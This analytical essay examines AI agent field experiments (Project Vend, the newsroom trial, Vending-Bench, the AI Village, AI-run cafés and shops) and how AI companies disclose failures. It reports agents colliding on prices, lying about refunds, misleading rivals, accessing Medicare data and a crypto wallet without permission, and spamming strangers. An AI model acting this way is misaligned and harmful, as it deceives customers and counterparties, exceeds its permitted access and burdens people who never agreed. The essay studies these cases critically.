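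Anthropic gave the newsroom trial one paragraph, which mentioned the free goods but not the loss. Its chart of weekly profits shows no bad week that autumn, so the chart either leaves out the newsroom machine or offsets that machine's loss with profits from others. Excluding a machine that dozens of people were trying to bankrupt would be reasonable, but Anthropic should have told readers if it did.

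### Chaos as progress

Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told Stern that earlier models would have done far worse and that even this chaos was enormous progress. ("Enormous progress" is Stern's paraphrase, although Wilkins printed it as a quotation.) Graham also expected that Claudius or a similar model would probably make its owner a lot of money one day.

The newsroom trial can't show whether Graham was right about progress, because the two versions weren't tested under the same conditions. The journalists had a week of practice on the old version before they met the new one, which also had a boss and different tools. Stern didn't report separate losses for the two versions, and both ended up giving everything away. Graham had better evidence from Anthropic's own shop, which had gone from losses to profits, and from the general improvement of models. The claim may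 well be true, but Graham could probably have called any newsroom result progress.

Anthropic's written report was more careful. It described a wide gap between a capable agent and a completely robust one, which fits what the journalists found.

Graham also said the model in the experiment had fewer guardrails than the models Anthropic provides to Claude's users. If so, the commercial version might not have given away its stock as easily, but nobody reported testing it in the newsroom. Graham's remark is also vague. Anthropic's report says only that the company added no sophisticated new defences, which doesn't mean it removed existing ones.

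If the experimental set-up differs from what customers buy, the profits in Anthropic's office, like the failures, are weaker evidence about the product. Some readers missed this caveat. Wilkins, for example, called the newsroom agent Anthropic's most advanced model, though Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November.

### What a company could gain

A company that admits its agent went broke may be easier to believe when it later reports a profit. The failure may also make people like the agent more. Stern wrote that morale in the newsroom soared as profits collapsed, and that Claudius became an oddly real colleague whom people teased and tried to outsmart.

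The risk is also small, because the newsroom's machine could lose only a little money and the people it dealt with had agreed to take part. An agent that loses a patient's records could produce just as much coverage, but no company would want that kind of attention.

An early failure also gives the next model a low baseline to beat. Suppose a shop's monthly results depend on luck alone, and the company writes about a month only if it is among the worst sixth. The following month will beat the published one 11 times out of 12, although nothing has improved. This probably doesn't explain the improvement in Project Vend, because Anthropic reported the shop's first weeks instead of picking its worst ones, and the later profits lasted for months. It would be a bigger concern if a company published one disastrous trial and then one good one.

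The publicity also reflected badly on the technology. Wilkins concluded from the trial that it was "woefully underdeveloped" for real economic tasks, and Stern called the agents a case study in how inadequate such software can be. FlowingData, a blog about statistics and charts, found the story a little less amusing because it assumed Anthropic had known what would happen. Anthropic surely expected some of it, since its own employees had spent months getting free goods from the same agent. But people who hire testers to break something generally expect it to break, so that expectation doesn't show that Anthropic wanted a funny story more than it wanted the test.

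### The spilled coffee

Advertisers have a theory about why blunders can help. In 1966 the psychologists Elliot Aronson, Ben Willerman and Joanne Floyd played male students at the University of Minnesota a recording of an actor posing as a quiz contestant. The contestant got either 92% or 30% of the difficult questions right, and in half of the recordings he then spilled coffee on himself. The students rated how much they liked him.

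| Contestant | Liking score without the spill | Liking score with the spill | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% correct | 20.8 | 30.2 | +9.4 |
| 30% correct | 17.8 | −2.5 | −20.3 |

Psychologists call this the pratfall effect. Shotton, who writes about psychology and marketing, gives the example of two equally good job candidates and suggests that the one who knocks over a coffee will get the job.

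The result supports Anthropic's approach less than it may seem to. The blunder lowered the mediocre contestant's popularity by more than twice as much as it raised the able contestant's. Spilling the coffee also had nothing to do with the quiz. Claudius's job was to make money from a shop, so giving away the stock is more like getting the questions wrong.

Whether the story helps Anthropic may therefore depend on what readers already think of Claude. A programmer who uses it every day knows it is good at other work, and may see the free PlayStation as a minor, endearing mistake. A shop owner who has never used it, and is wondering whether to trust an agent with purchasing, sees it fail at the job they are considering it for.

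Studies of robots have mixed results but mostly fit this distinction. *Understandable Robots* (2022) cites several experiments in which people thought faulty robots less competent or less trustworthy, and one in which they liked a faulty robot more. The fault in that last experiment was unrelated to the robot's task. In *Help, Anyone?* (2016), people rated a malfunctioning robot as less intelligent and, in one of two conditions, less likable. *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (2017) found no significant change in likability, but with about 18 participants it could easily have missed one.

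The type of fault may also matter. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), participants watched a robot fail and then bet on its next attempt. Slips, where a robot carries out the right plan badly, lowered its perceived reliability by 3.40 points on average, and lapses, where it forgets something, lowered it by 2.46. Two planning failures lowered it by only 1.68 and 0.67. The researchers called the evidence for a difference weak. If the difference holds for software, people might forgive an agent that carries out a bad plan well, such as ordering a fish, more easily than one that loses an order, although the bad plan may be the worse sign for a shop.

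Research on companies is more relevant. In *Stealing Thunder* (2005), Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found that people thought a company more credible when it revealed a crisis itself than when someone else did. For *Mea Culpa* (2004), Fiona Lee, Christopher Peterson and Larissa Tiedens compared 21 years of annual reports from 14 companies. Companies that blamed bad results on things within their control tended to have higher share prices a year later. That may be partly because well-run companies find it easier to admit mistakes, so the admissions themselves may have had little effect on share prices.

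Some evidence also suggests that a small flaw can help sell a product. Danit Ein-Gar, Baba Shiv and Zakary Tormala reported this effect in *When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming* (2012), but only when the flaw was minor, came after the good points, and reached people who weren't thinking hard about the choice. The newsroom story meets few of these conditions, because the failure was total and appeared in the headline.

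Based on these studies, I think the stories probably made Anthropic more credible and Claude more likable among people who already admired it, but did little to persuade anyone to let an agent run a shop. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Researchers could survey Claude's users and non-users before and after they read Stern's article, asking whether they like, trust and would pay for such an agent.

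### Failures that were not funny

The contrast with OpenAI's disclosures from 2026 shows how differently companies and the public treat a failure when it affects people who never agreed to take part. The difference isn't about which company is more honest, as Anthropic has also published failures that weren't funny, including the lies its models told in Andon Labs' simulations.

In early September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not told the public about this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports of misconduct. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026)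 pointed out that the framework is voluntary. OpenAI can therefore still choose not to disclose a case.

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases. Most dated from May or June, but the company had discovered or disclosed them only months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one case that OpenAI marked as critical, an agent took 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. These reports contain odd details too, but OpenAI did not present them as comedy. It said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*).

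The most consequential failure involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and government staff noticed the message the next day. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

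The agency therefore waited 83 days for a warning. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for up to 54 of those days, which is a failure of monitoring. It did know for at least the last 29, and only the delay after it knew can be a failure of candour.

The 83-day delay mattered in Australia because the agency had a hole in its website that it could have closed. A delay of that length is not unusual for a funny story. Anthropic published the blazer episode 87 days after it ended, and nobody minded, because the people Claudius had confused already knew and no one else needed to act.

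| | Blazer episode | Newsroom trial | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or bodies affected | Anthropic's and Andon Labs' staff | Journalists who had agreed to the test | A government agency that had not agreed |
| When they learned of it | At once | At once | After 83 days |
| Direct harm | Some confusion | More than $1,000 | Access to non-public data |
| Consequence for the developer | Amused coverage | Amused and hostile coverage | Plans for a regulator and new penalties |

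Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). He later called the breach "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as minor (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The government now plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies that don't report cybersecurity incidents quickly. The breach may have done little more direct damage than the free PlayStation, yet it led to proposals for new laws. Consent and delay seem to explain those proposals better than the size of the loss does.

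### Candour or strategy

Anthropic's defenders can fairly reply that critics have long asked AI companies to publish their failures, and that companies will learn to keep quiet if critics dismiss every published failure as marketing. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had taken an internal model offline because of misbehaviour. thezvi wrote in *openai shares some alignment problems* that OpenAI kept the report off its official account for fear that it would look like self-promotional hype. The blogger thought the model was still severely misaligned, but praised OpenAI for pausing it and for its candour.

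I find this reply convincing for any single story. The newsroom trial gave reporters material that Anthropic could not easily control, and the resulting article was harsh. Even if Anthropic hoped for publicity, readers learned something true about its agent. But a company could tell every story honestly and still choose mostly harmless ones, which the reply doesn't address.

A candid company would decide what to report before it knows the result, warn those affected before it thinks about an audience, and publish failures that might lose it customers about as readily as funny ones. These practices would help to distinguish candour from strategy. Anthropic told readers about the newsroom trial but left out the loss, and it hasn't said whether it would have published its report on the same day if the journalists had found something frightening. OpenAI's framework at least sets out rules in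 advance, although OpenAI decides whether to follow them.

Outsiders can also estimate how many failures a company leaves out if they find some independently. Suppose researchers found ten incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI had already published five of them. That would suggest that OpenAI publishes about half, so its 19 published cases would imply a total of about 38. That total would be too low if the researchers and OpenAI tend to find the same conspicuous incidents, such as posts on public websites, and miss those inside private systems. The German wiki is one known omission, but one case is far too few for an estimate.

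Mandatory reporting would make such guesses less necessary. Australia accepted a recommendation to consider compulsory, time-limited reports of misaligned behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government has not released the full review behind that recommendation, and Albanese suggested the reason was national security, so it evidently accepts that some secrecy is legitimate. A reporting law would also reduce the credit a company gets for disclosing a serious incident, since it would have no choice. Companies would presumably still choose whether to publish funny stories, such as those about tungsten cubes and live fish.

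## Why so many experiments ask agents to make money

The choice of task determines which mistakes an agent can make and which of them anyone will notice. The tungsten cubes and the live fish came from an agent told to run a shop at a profit. Giving away stock is a failure only if the agent is supposed to sell it, and testing the same model at chess would not have revealed that weakness.

*Agents of Chaos*, a university trial from February 2026, gave agents email and chat accounts but no profit goal. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, and some reported finishing tasks they had not finished, problems that a shop's financial records would not show clearly.

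### Who chose which task

The table below sorts 22 trials by task and adds two marketplaces where agents bargain with one another, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) and Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace. It is a hand count, not a survey, and favours projects that sought publicity. The AI Village appears three times because its staff keep changing the goal.

| Task | Trials | Who chose the task |
|---|---|---|
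| Running a business | 8 | Andon Labs (Project Vend, Andon Market, the Stockholm café, Vending-Bench, Make Me a Million-Bench and a challenge for its office agent, Bengt); AI Digest (a merchandise contest in the AI Village); university and other researchers (AutoVend) |
| Trading investments | 2 | Nof1 (Alpha Arena); HKU Business School (its partial retest) |
| Fundraising | 1 | AI Digest (a charity appeal in the AI Village) |
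| Bargaining for other people | 2 | Anthropic (Project Deal); Microsoft (Magentic Marketplace) |
| Play | 4 | Anthropic and Joel Zhang (Pokémon); Kaggle (chess); the ARC Prize Foundation (ARC-AGI-3) |
| Building software | 2 | Anthropic (the compiler); Cursor (the browser) |
| Office errands | 2 | Andon Labs and Fortune (conference supplies); university researchers (*Agents of Chaos*) |
| Public service | 1 | AI Digest (a park clean-up in the AI Village) |
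| Care | 0 | |

In 11 of the 22 trials, the agent's job was to bring in money through business, trading or fundraising. Andon Labs chose the task in six of those 11, so one small firm accounts for much of the pattern.

### Why a bank balance is a convenient score

A bank balance is cheap to measure because the software calculates it as the agent works. *JobBench* (2026) points out that GDPval, a test of professional tasks, relies on expert graders instead. A balance also shows small improvements, even among the best models. The founders of Andon Labs told Latent Space that many tests scored in percentages contain so many errors that there is no real difference between scores of 92 and 93 percent.

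Results in dollars are also easy to compare and to put in a headline. A developer can tell customers how much more its new model earned than the last one without explaining the unit.

The founders also had the idea because people in early 2025 were starting to talk about billion-dollar companies with one employee, and companies with none. Vending seemed about the simplest business for testing this.

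Lukas Petersson told Latent Space, though, that keeping only the number from a long run and throwing away the rest would be "very wasteful".

### How far the safety reason goes

Anthropic gave a safety reason for the choice. In its first report on Project Vend, it wrote that an AI able to improve itself and earn money without human help would be "a striking new actor in economic and political life". It added that advanced AIs might have their own reasons to acquire resources without oversight. An agent that could pay for its own computing would be harder to stop, because its owner couldn't shut it down by cutting its budget.

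This is a good reason to measure how well agents can earn money, but a weaker reason to have them run a shop. Claudius, the agent in Project Vend, had starting money from its owners, and people restocked its fridge and checked its purchases. An AI that wanted money without its owners' knowledge would more likely sell work online or trade, since neither requires physical stock.

Andon Labs came closer to that situation when it told Bengt to earn a small sum and let it choose how. (Axel Backlund, the other founder, couldn't remember whether the target was $100 or $1,000.) Bengt immediately signed up to TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, both as a worker and as a customer, and looked for a price difference to exploit. It also started a design studio and tried to sell simple graphics for $100. Petersson thought this provided no value to anyone.

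Telling an agent to make money also tests whether it can, not whether it is inclined to. A model that earns $10,000 when told to may never try to earn money when its job is to answer email. To find out whether agents gather resources unprompted, researchers would have to give them a different task and see whether they start collecting money anyway. Anthropic's safety reason therefore supports a few tests of how much agents can earn with as little human help as possible, and other tests with no money goal.

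### What "whatever it takes" brought out

In its published instructions for Project Vend, Anthropic told the agent to "generate profits". Vending-Bench 2 uses stronger language, telling the model to "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". According to an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, adds a threat that only the most profitable will keep operating after a year and that the others "will be shut down".

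Claude Opus 4.6 used aggressive tactics to maximize its balance. Futurism reported that it formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, then congratulated itself on the result. It steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later. It also sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors who badly needed stock.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an email from Opus 4.6 to a rival business run by Gemini 3 Pro under the name Charlie Downs. Opus openly proposed that both businesses charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water "to keep margins healthy for everyone", and offered to share its supplier contacts.

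In a smaller incident, Opus 4.6 told a simulated customer that it would refund $3.50 for a faulty product, but never did. The founders told Latent Space that the model had considered being honest, but reasoned that every dollar mattered and that skipping the refund risked only bad reviews.

One interviewer said that the simulation had no consequences for lying. If so, an agent that owed 100 refunds of $3.50 would finish the year $350 richer by promising them all and paying none. A real shop that did this would lose customers and probably face complaints to card companies. Dishonesty therefore helps an agent's score more than it would help a real shop's profits, at least for small lies that customers can easily detect.

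### Whether the test measures the model or the instruction

Andon Labs changed the prompt for some models so that only ethics counted towards their score, and those models stopped misbehaving. Petersson told Latent Space that prompts between this and a demand for pure profit produced intermediate behaviour. Backlund said the agent behaved worse when told that it was in a simulation and its actions affected nobody. The founders gave no figures for these tests.

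The ethics-only prompt removes the reason to cheat, so it can't show whether a model would make money honestly if asked to. The intermediate prompts are more relevant to a shop owner, who wants both profit and honesty.

Research on pricing agents has also found that a prompt's wording affects the prices they set. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with two prompts, neither of which mentioned collusion. One stressed long-run profit, while the other pointed out that lower prices can increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices, sometimes higher than a monopolist would choose. The agents given the first prompt already understood that lower prices could increase sales, so the second prompt seems to have drawn attention to this fact rather than taught agents something new.

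Telling agents to behave well doesn't always help customers, however. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that agents told to avoid collusion made less profit, but their average prices rose, so both the businesses and their customers were worse off. Judged by profit alone, the instructions would have looked successful.

Agents' behaviour depends on the model as well as the wording. Li and colleagues studied 2,583 emails between agents in Vending-Bench Arena and classified 12.6% as misaligned, meaning they contained false claims, manipulation, price-fixing or threats. The rate for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%. Rates varied more between versions from the same developer than between developers' averages, although some models sent too few emails to rank reliably. When Andon Labs put Fable 5 against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5,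 only Fable 5 initiated price collusion. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later moved towards it anyway.

Vending-Bench therefore measures how a particular model responds to a particular instruction. An employee told to do "whatever it takes" normally understands that the law still applies, though a model's defender can say that the phrase gives permission to play hard, and that honest people bluff at poker. Petersson argued that many customers will write aggressive prompts, and doubted that a model should do something just because a prompt tells it to. I think the test is useful for predicting what a careless customer might get, but not for judging a model's character in general.

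Petersson also compared the problem to a violent video game. Nobody worries much when a person kills a character in one, because people can tell a game from real life, but he wasn't confident that models can.

Even good behaviour is hard to interpret. Andon Labs thought that when Opus 4.8 refused to act unethically, it was usually to avoid a penalty in the simulation. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Both models could refuse to join the same cartel, but Opus 4.8 might join if there were no sign that anyone was checking.

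Researchers disagree about how much of the misconduct is deliberate. Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested 20 models in a study with Andon Labs. He said in Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) that the misconduct "was not an accident" and that agents did it to increase profits. Agents in these simulations also paid for the text they processed, and some stopped reviewing refund requests because even considering them cost money.

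Li and colleagues, who drew on the same collection of Arena runs, give reasons for caution. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims, such as a payment the agent had never made. Of the 218 misaligned emails for which they had the model's reasoning, only 33 showed clear intent, mostly to fix prices. Another 69 emails looked innocent, but the reasoning behind them showed the agent knew it was misrepresenting something. The researchers saw only summaries of the reasoning, so they probably missed some intent. Soltes's description fits the cartels and refused refunds well, but many of the false claims may have come from confusion.

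Both studies describe the instructions as neutral about conduct. Li and colleagues searched the prompts they could read for words about deception or collusion and found none. But that search would miss "whatever it takes" or a threat of shutdown, so it doesn't rule out pressure to misbehave. Petersson, whose company designed the simulation, is one of the study's four authors. An outside team might have looked harder at the prompt, though his involvement is no reason to distrust the counts, which were similar when two other companies' models did the classifying.

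A clearer test would run each model with several prompts, such as "maximize profit", "maximize profit within the law" and "treat customers fairly and stay solvent". A model that lied under all three would worry any owner. If it lied only under the first, the owner could largely avoid the problem by writing better instructions.

### What the balance leaves out

Profit alone doesn't show whether an agent refuses or stops when it should. In the first Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business was failing and that it should close and keep its remaining money. That may have been sensible, but the simulation had no way to close the business and went on charging $2 a day. The model reported the charges to the FBI as cybercrime, and its messages became more frantic when nobody replied. In Project Vend, Claudius refused requests for sensitive items and for help making harmful substances.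 Anthropic mentioned these refusals in its report, but on a chart of profits a correct refusal looks the same as a missed sale.

A business's profit doesn't include the burdens its agent puts on other people. If Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café, places a late order and a wholesaler spends an hour dealing with it, the cost of that hour appears in the wholesaler's accounts, not the café's. Backlund worried that agents might send huge numbers of sales emails to strangers. Each email costs the sender almost nothing, so an agent with a profit goal has a reason to send more even if nearly every recipient is annoyed.

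An agent's earnings may not show whether anyone wanted it there. *JobBench* argues that tests based mainly on the economic value of work tell "a replacement story". An alternative is to start with the tasks workers would like to hand over. *JobBench* cites earlier research that asked workers about this task by task, but their answers wouldn't show what customers or suppliers want.

### Agents that bargain for other people

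Marketplace experiments can measure some of these things because the agents represent people with different interests. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees for Project Deal and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then bargained on Slack without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods, including a snowboard that went to someone who already owned an identical one.

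Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market to compare models. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which is a lot when the median price was $12.

People hardly noticed the difference between Opus's and Haiku's deals. They rated the fairness of the deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, on a seven-point scale where 4 was fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. If they had been choosing at random, at least 17 would have picked Opus about 17% of the time.

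This result could help Anthropic sell its more expensive model, since it suggests that customers with a cheaper agent lose money without knowing it. Anthropic instead presented it as a warning about inequality. Random assignment makes the comparison credible however the company uses it. The finding that 46% would pay for such a service is weaker evidence of demand, because the respondents were Anthropic employees who had volunteered.

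Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or sales in Project Deal. This doesn't contradict the evidence from Vending-Bench, because the instructions changed how an agent haggled, not its goal. The agents were also trading colleagues' belongings, and nobody had threatened to shut them down.

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace is a simulation in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. It measures how well customers do, how efficiently agents search, and whether agents are biased or open to manipulation. In the simulation, agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave a fast offer a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better one. Sellers' profits alone would not reveal this bias, because a business that won by replying first would still look successful.

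### Which jobs the tests cover

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks with all 1,016 occupations in a US government database. They used a language model to match the benchmarks' tasks to kinds of work, and human checkers agreed with its matches about 90% of the time. Most of the benchmark tasks involved computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment.

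| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |

The 43 benchmarks also give little coverage to personal care or to dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs. Vending-Bench isn't among them, and running a shop involves both management and dealing with people. Experiments with AI shopkeepers therefore fill a gap, though they have their own bias towards profit.

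Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance mainly to convenience, because researchers prefer tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. If researchers had chosen tasks by their share of wages, they would have tested management much more, since it accounts for a large share of all wages. But developers also sell a lot of coding tools, so convenience and commercial interest both favour tests of programming. *JobBench* puts more emphasis on economic value, but it discusses only a few workplace tests, such as GDPval, rather than the whole field.

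An agent's work in care would be especially hard to score in dollars, since it could save a nursing home money by cutting visits short. Researchers could ask residents and staff whether the agent had helped them, as Anthropic surveyed its employees. But the people in Project Deal didn't notice when a weaker agent cost them money, so a trial in care would also need someone independent to check how residents were doing.

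## The charge that the experiments normalize autonomous AI

Some critics would object to agent field experiments even if every published result were accurate. They think the stories normalize autonomous AI, meaning that people get used to agents running things before anyone knows how to make that safe.

*Prepare for That Stupid World* (Ploum, 2025) made this charge the day after The Wall Street Journal published its story about the vending machine in its newsroom. Ploum, a writer and engineer, called the story "pure advertising" for both the newspaper and Anthropic. Ploum argued that the chatbot added nothing, since vending machines have worked without AI for nearly a century and people still had to stock this one. Ploum expected viewers to laugh at the chatbot and conclude that AI needed improving, without asking why it was there. In the Journal's video, an Anthropic employee said the best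 anyone could do was "probably prepare for that world", and Ploum complained that none of the journalists seemed to care.

Readers who discussed the essay online answered that the agent was replacing a manager who chooses stock and sets prices, not the machine itself, and that no business could afford to pay a person to do that full-time for one fridge. They also said Anthropic's testers had picked about the simplest business they could find to see how an agent fails. Another reader thought the company wanted to learn from the failures and get something viral to show investors.

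These replies answer the complaint that the trial was pointless, but a useful test can still get people used to an idea. Ploum mostly asserted that this trial does, without arguing for it. The implied argument is that people see agents handling money and staff, familiarity makes them less careful, the companies behind the agents benefit, and acceptance then grows faster than safety. Each claim could be true or false independently of the others.

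### Hiring and firing

Kajetan Grzelczak first thought the barista advertisement was a joke because it appeared on 1 April. He got the job after a 30-minute interview with Mona, the agent that runs Andon Labs' Stockholm café, according to the Agence France-Presse report in Nova News. He said the pay was good, but that Mona messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself. A barista told Euronews (2026) that Mona was "surprisingly a good boss" and communicated well. Andon Labs said it would have stepped in if Mona had offered bad pay, but it apparently had no similar limit on messages at night.

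Luna, the agent at Andon Market in San Francisco, hired three people. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI, so some may not have known that an AI was judging them.

Luna's decision to dismiss one of the three workers made news in August. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months Luna had given warnings and arranged extra training without taking any contractual action. It had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Andon Labs eventually asked it to search its memory for the policy and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the firm reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

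Andon Labs announced that, as far as it knew, an AI boss had fired a human employee for the first time. It also wrote that the agent, Luna, had "needed a nudge", as quoted in Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026). Luna had just been told to reread the lateness rules and then to assess someone who was late for three shifts in four, which left it little to decide. Barmann also felt that people had led Luna to the decision. The headlines may have made some people more used to autonomous AI, but they suggested a more independent agent than the one in the shop.

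The dismissal also doesn't fit the usual picture of a heartless machine. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. The worker's lateness had left the shop closed for hours, and the worker had once gone out for snacks after Luna withdrew permission. A remaining employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and that his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". He worried more about the shop's failure to make money. After the dismissal, Luna moved too quickly, recommending a replacement who had missed the first interview. Petersson warned that developers are increasingly training models to be ruthless in pursuing their goals, so a later agent might be less patient.

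Andon Labs remains the legal employer, so workers have someone to hold responsible. According to Lichtenberg, the company wrote when the shop opened that nobody's livelihood depended on an AI's judgment alone, and added "For now". In April, SFist ran a headline about Luna paying female employees less. With three employees, a difference in pay alone can't show bias, but the company still has to answer for it.

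Petersson, the founder, also told Fortune that Sweden's labour authorities had scrutinised the café and that it passed, but the account gives no detail about what the inspectors examined. Passing presumably means that the company met its duties as an employer, not that officials approved of AI managers. The European Union's AI Act deals with such managers more directly. The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* explains that the Act treats many systems for recruitment, task allocation and dismissal as high-risk.

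### The Christmas emails

On 22 December 2025, staff at the AI Village told ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed appreciating it, but the agents mostly counted sent emails. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reports that they had logged 157 acts by Christmas Day and mentions one confirmed positive response, from someone with a chair-caning business.

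One email thanked Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, retrieved the agents' transcripts and reconstructed what happened. Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address with a trick that reveals the email addresses of people who contribute code on GitHub. About six minutes after reporting the address, it confirmed that it had sent the message. Pike answered with a public post, much of it swearing, and wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he was this angry.

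Other people received these messages too. Rich Hickey, who created the language Clojure, got one from Claude Haiku 4.5 and published a sarcastic letter of thanks to the AI industry (Hickey, *Thanks AI!*). The developer Dan Abramov wrote to the agents that spamming people is not a kindness. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop." The last two replies come from AI Digest's summary, which a Claude model wrote. The summary seems to have at least one time wrong, because it puts van Rossum's reply 18 minutes before the transcripts show an agent emailing him.

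The staff had a warning earlier that autumn, when four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks, most of them containing errors, according to AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so few people can have received one. Adam Binksmith, who helped create the AI Village, admitted that the staff should probably have changed the instructions then. On 26 December the staff told the agents to send no unsolicited email, and soon afterwards told them to stop contributing to strangers' code.

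The episode is some evidence against the normalization argument, since many people who encountered an agent at work got angry rather than getting used to it. Their complaints led to a stricter rule within days.

### Whether familiarity lowers people's guard

The best-known evidence that people get used to agents comes from Anthropic. Its employees had spent months trying to trick the agent in their office shop, and in December 2025 the company wrote that having an AI-run business there had become "surprisingly normal", which it called worthy of further research. To a critic, that may sound like an admission that the experiments normalize autonomous AI, because people who knew the agent's faults unusually well had become less interested in testing it. But they may have just run out of new tricks to try. Anthropic didn't report asking them whether they trusted the agent more, and employees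 of an AI company are not typical of the public.

Psychologists have studied a simpler kind of familiarity since 1968, when Robert Zajonc found that people tend to like nonsense words and unfamiliar symbols more after seeing them repeatedly. Robert Bornstein pooled 208 such experiments in 1989 and found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, which means exposure accounted for roughly 7% of the variation in liking. Most of these experiments used things people had no prior opinion about, but many people already have strong opinions about AI. Liking a symbol is also very different from letting an agent spend money.

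Research on automation bears more directly on the worry about carelessness. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers caught many more of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing than when it stayed constant. This suggests that people relax when a machine seems dependable, and that an agent known for ordering useless tomatoes may keep its staff alert. On this evidence, a shop that runs smoothly for a year would make people less careful than the chaotic stories that Ploum objected to.

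People can also get used to something by losing interest in it. The Stockholm café drew between 50 and 80 curious customers a day in its first weeks, according to Nova News, but by November it made fewer than ten sales on most days, as Tuutti reported. Visitors don't always buy something, so the figures aren't quite comparable, but the drop is large. It shows that the novelty wore off, but not that the people who stopped coming approve of AI managers.

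In September 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier received two emails from AI agents and responded far more mildly than Pike had. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier (2026) called them "vaguely coherent" and joked that plenty of humans write to him in the same way. A critic could attribute the milder reaction to nine months of normalization, but it could also reflect differences between the two men, the content of the emails, or their timing, since Pike's arrived on Christmas Day.

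### What national polls can show

National polls don't show that the experiments have made Americans comfortable with AI. In October 2026, AP-NORC reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* and found this pattern in all five.

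These polls can't isolate the effect of an AI-run shop, because respondents were also reacting to news about jobs, data centres, cyberattacks and much else. The effect would also be too small to detect. Suppose that 5% of adults read about these experiments, and that one in ten of those readers stops thinking AI is moving too fast. The national figure would fall from 64% to 63.5%. Pollsters would have to question about 74,000 people before the stories appeared and another 74,000 afterwards for a change that small to equal two standard errors.

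A deeper problem with using the polls to answer Ploum is that people can dislike something and still come to regard it as ordinary, as many do with advertising. Ploum complained that the video told viewers to get used to AI. That is a worry about resignation, which a poll about the pace of AI doesn't measure.

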